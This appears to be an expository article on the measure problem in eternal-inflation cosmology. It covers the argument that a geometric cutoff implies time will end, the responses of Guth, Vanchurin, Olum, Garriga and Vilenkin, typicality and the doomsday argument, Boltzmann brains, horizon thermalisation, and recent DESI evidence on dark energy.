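To keep their view, Guth and Vanchurin must deny the no-news axiom. They must accept that a person's probability for a settled fact, such as how a coin landed, can change merely because time passes, even when she has learned nothing and nobody could have died or been duplicated.

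Olum doesn't accept the end of time either, even though it would satisfy both of his axioms. Physicists introduced the cutoff to handle an infinite universe, and he sees no reason to turn it into a physical boundary that makes the universe finite. One could equally well conclude that inflation isn't eternal, or that the universe is a simulation on a very large but finite computer. He concludes that nobody yet knows how to define probabilities in an infinite universe, which isn't evidence that the universe is finite.

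### Sleeping Beauty

Guth and Vanchurin defend changing probabilities partly by comparing their case to the Sleeping Beauty problem. In the usual version, a fair coin decides whether experimenters wake Beauty once or twice, and a drug makes her forget the first waking. Philosophers have debated for decades whether, on waking, she should assign a probability of one half or one third to the result that leads to a single waking.

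Guth and Vanchurin and, separately, Olum discuss a version with duplication. A coin has landed out of sight. At a set time, if it shows heads, an exact copy of Beauty and her room appears. They put the probability of heads at one half before that time and two-thirds after it, by the same kind of counting that Freivogel applied to one Earth or two. So they agree that probabilities can change over time, at least when duplication is possible.

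In the alarm-clock experiment, each volunteer wakes only once from the original sleep before answering, whichever way the coin lands. The counting that gives Beauty two-thirds therefore gives the volunteer one half in any finite set of completed experiments. Someone who accepts two-thirds for Beauty has no reason yet to accept 4 to 1 for the volunteer.

Guth and Vanchurin find the missing copies elsewhere in the multiverse, where eternal inflation keeps producing new copies of the experiment. But each new copy includes a short sleeper as well as a long one, so copying alone keeps their numbers equal. Their numbers differ only when a cutoff excludes more late wakings than early ones, and the dispute is over whether that exclusion should affect anyone's beliefs.

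### A later response

Garriga and Vilenkin (2012) accept Olum's point in *Watchers of the multiverse*. They propose a measure that follows a single endless worldline, which they call the watcher, and counts the events it passes through. The paradox also arises in this measure, because expansion tends to separate a sleeper from the watcher's path, making the watcher less likely to pass through the end of a long sleep than the end of a short one. Garriga and Vilenkin accept that this breaks the principle that probabilities shouldn't change without new information, and they know of no existing measure that avoids the problem.

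They keep the rule anyway, because the bias is mild and contradicts no observation. Counting every process whose beginning the watcher passes through would treat long and short sleeps equally, but it would cause a worse problem. When a patch of space inflates to e^N times its original width, its volume and the number of observers it produces both grow by a factor of e^(3N). If each patch counted from its beginning, this factor would dominate the probabilities. In models where the amount of inflation affects the strength of the density variations that later form galaxies, typical observers would then live in surroundings barely able to support life, far harsher than ours.

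## What it costs to reject each assumption

Guth and Vanchurin claim that all three assumptions can hold without time ending, but they accept that probabilities can change without new information. Anyone who finds both an end of time and such changes in probability unacceptable has to give up typicality, geometric cutoffs or eternal inflation.

### Typicality

Bousso and colleagues defend typicality by pointing out that counting agrees with quantum mechanics in the laboratory. Any replacement for typicality would have to do the same, because a laboratory experiment is an observation like any other, except that the observer controls the starting conditions.

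Olum doubts that anything can replace the assumption that we are typical observers. In an infinite universe, infinitely many people toss a fair coin a hundred times and get a hundred heads. We normally think we are unlikely to be among them because such people are rare. If we can't reason as typical observers, Olum sees no way to recover the ordinary meaning of "unlikely".

Philosophers have asked what justifies the typicality assumption. In *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures*, Dorr and Arntzenius (2016) consider a theory on which almost everyone who performs an experiment gets a different result from ours. Our result is logically consistent with the theory, so it isn't obvious why the result should count against the theory. Dorr and Arntzenius develop a Bayesian framework for such cases, including those with infinite populations, and say that it makes sense of how cosmologists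 reason. The framework uses self-locating priors, which are the probabilities a person gives, before considering her evidence, to being at a particular place in a particular world. These priors can cover an infinite population if they are unequal. For example, weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to one without requiring anyone's worldline to end.

Unequal weights favour some observers over others who have exactly the same evidence. *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability* (Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) finds that such a bias helps against some sceptical arguments but causes puzzles about deferring to known chances and about reflection, the principle that present probabilities should match those a person expects to have later. The alarm-clock volunteer already violates reflection under equal weights, so giving them up may not remove that problem.

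*Against Self-Location* (2024) uses Bertrand's paradox to argue that equal weighting isn't a basic principle of rationality. In the paradox, what counts as "equal" depends on how one describes the possibilities. If a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres, giving every length equal weight makes the chance of a side below 1 centimetre 1/2, but giving every volume equal weight makes it 1/8. The paper concludes that some reasoning about multiverses may be unsound.

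Azhar (2016), in *Three Aspects of Typicality in Multiverse Cosmology*, argues that we can neither assume we are typical nor ignore the question. In his simplified models, the assumption we make about typicality affects how many kinds of particle are predicted to make up most of the dark matter. He would therefore test that assumption together with a theory and a measure, though he shows that different combinations can make the same prediction.

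The argument still predicts an end of time if a critic departs only moderately from typicality. As long as the cutoff defines the possible histories and interrupted lives have some weight, the probability of an interruption is positive. Changing the weights changes when time is expected to end, but a critic can avoid the conclusion only by giving interrupted lives no weight at all.

### The doomsday argument

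Typicality also underlies the doomsday argument, which infers the size of the future population from one's own birth rank. Suppose that either 200 billion or 200 trillion humans will ever live, with even odds, and that you are roughly the 100 billionth. If you are a random human, you are 1,000 times more likely to have that rank in the smaller population, so the odds shift to 1,000 to 1 in its favor. Reducing Suffering's *Anthropics without Reference Classes* notes that this result may depend on who is in the reference class, the group of which you consider yourself a random member.

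Bousso and colleagues derive the chance of an interruption from the growth rate of the multiverse. They don't use anyone's birth rank, which their observers couldn't know.

One can reject the doomsday argument and still accept Bousso and colleagues' argument. Freivogel's way of counting, which gave a probability of 2/3 to a second Earth, favours the larger human population by 1,000 to 1 before anyone considers birth rank. Birth rank favours the smaller population by the same factor, so the odds return to even. But this way of counting does not remove interrupted lives from a multiverse with a cutoff.

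### Experiments that start but do not finish

In 2011, Freivogel called it a matter of judgement whether the end of time makes every geometric cutoff unsatisfactory. Noorbala and Vanchurin (2010), in *Geocentric cosmology*, had already found a problem that is related to the alarm-clock paradox but involves no sleepers or memory loss.

They consider an experiment that begins and ends with a measurement. Any global time cutoff contains more beginnings of experiments than whole experiments. Suppose each experimenter measures the vacuum's energy twice, an hour apart, and a cutoff in scale factor time contains 100 beginnings in a slowly expanding vacuum and 100 in a fast one. Perhaps 90 experiments finish before the cutoff in the slow vacuum but only 50 in the fast one, because an hour there takes up more scale factor time.

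The first measurements give a probability of 1/2 for the slow vacuum. The second measurement always agrees with the first, so the probability of finding the slow vacuum both times should also be 1/2. But the slow vacuum accounts for 90 of the 140 whole experiments, or 64 per cent. This violates the rule that a joint probability equals the probability of the first result multiplied by the probability of the second given the first.

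In general, the ratio of slow to fast results is e^(γℓ(H₂ − H₁)) times as large among whole experiments as among beginnings, where ℓ is the length of the experiment, H₁ and H₂ are the slow and fast expansion rates, and γ is the growth rate of the multiverse. A later cutoff doesn't remove this factor. Noorbala and Vanchurin stress that the mathematics is consistent, because the counts are over different sets. The predictions conflict when someone uses all of these counts for the same experiment.

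An end of time would explain the numbers, since it would stop more experiments in the fast vacuum. Noorbala and Vanchurin don't consider that option, and they reject counting only the experiments that finish because doing so would give predictions that differ from known local physics. A cutoff in proper time avoids the mismatch, since an hour is the same length in every vacuum, but observations have ruled it out.

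Their alternative uses a measure only once, to give probabilities for the observer's initial surroundings. Ordinary physics then gives the probabilities of everything that follows. To describe more of the world, one works outwards from the laboratory, assuming that the fields inside a region depend on those outside only through the boundary between them. This replaces the infinite multiverse with the finite region the observer can access and a theory defined on that region's past boundary.

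In this scheme, no cutoff can interrupt an experiment, but someone still has to find the right initial probabilities. Bousso and colleagues doubt that a non-geometric measure of this kind can be both well defined and consistent with observation.

### Measures that count whole lives

A less drastic change would be to bend the cutoff around matter. If a person or a clock came into existence before the cutoff, the measure would count its whole history. Bousso and colleagues agree that nothing would then encounter the end of time, but they know of no well-defined rule that does this. Such a rule would have to specify what counts as a single system and when it begins. If a patch of inflating space counted as a single system, for example, the rule would have to include everything the patch later produced.

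Another option is to count by pocket universe, assigning a probability first to being in each pocket and then to being each observer inside it. Olum notes that such measures never cut through a worldline, so they satisfy his no-news axiom. But he says physicists have mostly abandoned them. These measures favor extreme values for the strength of the early density variations, and collisions between pockets spoil the uniformity that makes counting inside a pocket easy.

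They also make Boltzmann brains dominate. These are observers with false memories that random fluctuations assemble in otherwise empty space. Space with positive vacuum energy has a tiny temperature, so such fluctuations are possible but extremely rare. Freivogel estimates that a copy of the present Earth would take about 10^10 × e^(10^92) years to appear in our vacuum. But if a pocket lasts forever, any region that expands with it contains infinitely many Boltzmann brains and only finitely many ordinary observers. A typical observer would then be a Boltzmann brain in an empty universe, which isn't what we see.

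A geometric cutoff can keep Boltzmann brains out of the count because it discards the distant future, which is also why it interrupts some lives. But Freivogel finds that this works only if every vacuum decays faster than it produces them. The known string theory vacua appeared to meet this condition in 2011, but he warned that physicists "could find out otherwise any day".

Garriga and Vilenkin's watcher measure counts the whole of any extended event that the watcher's worldline passes through, so it needs no boundary surface. To make that worldline endless, Garriga and Vilenkin assume that collapsing regions of negative vacuum energy bounce into new regions instead of ending in a singularity. Events accumulate steadily along the worldline rather than exponentially, so the share still in progress at the stopping point shrinks to zero as that point moves later. The measure therefore gives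 no obvious point at which time would end, although it still produces the alarm-clock paradox.

The physicist Yasunori Nomura reached a similar picture from quantum mechanics. As Garriga and Vilenkin describe it, the probability that our region has some feature is the frequency with which a single worldline encounters that feature. Without a quantum theory of gravity, Nomura provisionally counts an observation if the worldline passes through the observer's head. Garriga and Vilenkin ask whose head that would be for the discovery of cosmic acceleration, which involved many people over a long period. Nomura considers his rule equivalent to using a fat geodesic as thick as a head, and fat geodesics produce the alarm-clock paradox.

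Olum finds it more promising to say that we can't describe two widely separated observers as existing at the same time. Then no observer would have to ask which of the two she is, and Olum's objections wouldn't arise. We would still need a specific procedure for calculating probabilities.

### The cosmological constant

Rejecting the causal patch also means losing its explanation of why the cosmological constant began to dominate at about the time observers appeared. The constant is proportional to 1/t_Λ², where t_Λ is the time when it begins to dominate, so values that dominate ten times earlier are about 100 times more common among vacua. But if observers live at 10t_Λ, distances have grown by a factor of about e^9 since t_Λ, and only about e^(−27) of the matter, or two parts in a trillion, is still in the patch. This reduction far outweighs the factor of 100. A measure that followed every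 galaxy to the end of its life would count the missing observers and remove most of this suppression.

This success is limited to positive values of the constant. When negative values are also possible, Garriga and Vilenkin find that the causal patch strongly favours a very small negative one, contrary to observation. Freivogel listed the same tendency as his other main worry about the leading cutoffs, but he did not call it a clear conflict with observation because of theoretical uncertainties.

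### Thermalisation at the horizon

Bousso and colleagues offer a way to make the end of time seem less strange, but it applies only to the causal patch. General relativity already allows time to end at singularities, where density and curvature become extreme. Their conclusion is more radical because it allows time to end in calm, nearly empty space as well.

Their interpretation comes from black hole complementarity. A black hole evaporates into radiation. If quantum mechanics preserves information, the radiation eventually carries the full quantum state of the star that collapsed, while the same state also exists inside the hole. Such copying is impossible in quantum mechanics. But no observer can see both copies, so the contradiction disappears if a theory describes only one causal patch at a time.

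To an observer who stays outside, a black hole's horizon behaves like a hot membrane. Anything that falls in heats up there and merges with the membrane, which later evaporates. This description is complete without the interior. According to someone falling into a large black hole, nothing special happens at the horizon, but by the time her account differs from the outside observer's, she can no longer send a message out.

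Bousso and colleagues apply the outside description to the boundary of a causal patch. An observer who reaches the boundary is thermalised: she merges with the hot horizon, as if she had fallen into a fire. This replaces an unexplained end to her time with a fairly conventional physical process. The new claim is that this could happen from her own point of view. The usual account builds the patch around the observer, so she can't leave it, but in eternal inflation one chooses the patch first, and she may be anywhere inside and so could reach the boundary.

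This has an odd result for someone who jumps into a black hole. General relativity alone would let her cross the horizon without incident, but Bousso and colleagues calculate that time would probably end before she reached it. They average over all the patches that contain her. Very few of the patches' central worldlines also fall into the hole, so most of the patches exclude its interior. Her chance of getting in is only of order m/t_Λ, roughly the size of the hole divided by the size of the cosmic horizon. For a hole of four million solar masses, like the one at the centre of our galaxy, that is about one in 10^16.

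### Whether inflation is eternal

Bousso and colleagues think that avoiding eternal inflation would require a new principle of nature. Eternal inflation requires only one long-lived vacuum with positive energy, called a de Sitter vacuum, and nothing in ordinary field theory makes such a vacuum unusual. String theory appears to contain many. Ordinary inflation, which fits the microwave background well, requires a very flat energy slope, whereas a de Sitter vacuum requires only a dip in the energy. They also argue that our own vacuum is probably de Sitter, because the evidence in 2010 suggested that dark energy was constant.

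That last point is now less secure. Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, which is always −1 for a cosmological constant. A common alternative lets w change over time, as w = w₀ + w_a(1 − a), where the scale factor a is 1 today. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (2026) combines the full Dark Energy Survey with galaxy maps from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) and finds w₀ of about −0.84 and w_a of about −0.53. On those figures, w rose above −1 when distances were 70 per cent of today's, and the density of dark energy has been falling since.

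The evidence that dark energy is changing is suggestive but below the usual five-sigma standard for a discovery. With the microwave background added, the preference for changing dark energy is 3.0 sigma, or 2.6 without supernovae. *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026) reports that recalibrating supernova data cut the strongest DESI combination from 4.2 sigma to 3.3. In *Study of dynamical dark energy using DESI DR2 BAO*, Wang, Wang and Zhang (2026) get between 2.1 and 3.7 sigma, depending on the supernova data and the formula for w. *Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 Bispectrum Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) finds no significant change in dark energy when almost nothing is added to the DESI data. Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026) reports that a more precise DESI result in July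 moved part of the evidence back towards a constant.

If dark energy does change, that would cast doubt on the assumption that our own vacuum is de Sitter, although dark energy could still settle at a positive value. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) mentions the remote possibility that expansion reverses and the universe collapses, which would end time here at an ordinary singularity. None of this rules out eternal inflation elsewhere, since our pocket universe could have formed from another long-lived vacuum.

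Physicists disagree about whether string theory allows such vacua. Hebecker cites an estimate of about 10^272,000 solutions of the theory, but says the constructions with positive vacuum energy still have to survive further scrutiny. Some string theorists conjecture that a consistent theory of quantum gravity allows no de Sitter vacua. A proof of this conjecture would rule out the kind of eternal inflation that Bousso and colleagues mainly rely on, in which bubbles form in a long-lived vacuum.

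Other objections concern eternal inflation driven by a slowly rolling field. Greenwood and Aguirre (2021), in *How generic is eternal inflation?*, explain that it requires density variations of order one, while those in the microwave background are about one part in 100,000. Eternal inflation would therefore require a very different earlier stage, which many models that fit the data don't have. Piccirilli, León and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Eternal Inflation*, argue that quantum uncertainty doesn't by itself make the field jump at random. They add spontaneous collapse of quantum states and find a version that fits the microwave background without eternal inflation. Neither objection rules out bubbles forming in a long-lived vacuum.

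Freivogel also argues that eternal inflation lies in our past. An eternally inflating universe contains infinitely many observers and the alternatives only finitely many, so if the universe had any chance of starting in a suitable vacuum, a typical observer lives in an eternally inflating one. Greenwood and Aguirre object that a similar argument about rival models of inflation makes sense only if nature realises a population of those models. Freivogel's argument also assumes typicality, so a critic who rejects typicality has less reason to accept eternal inflation.
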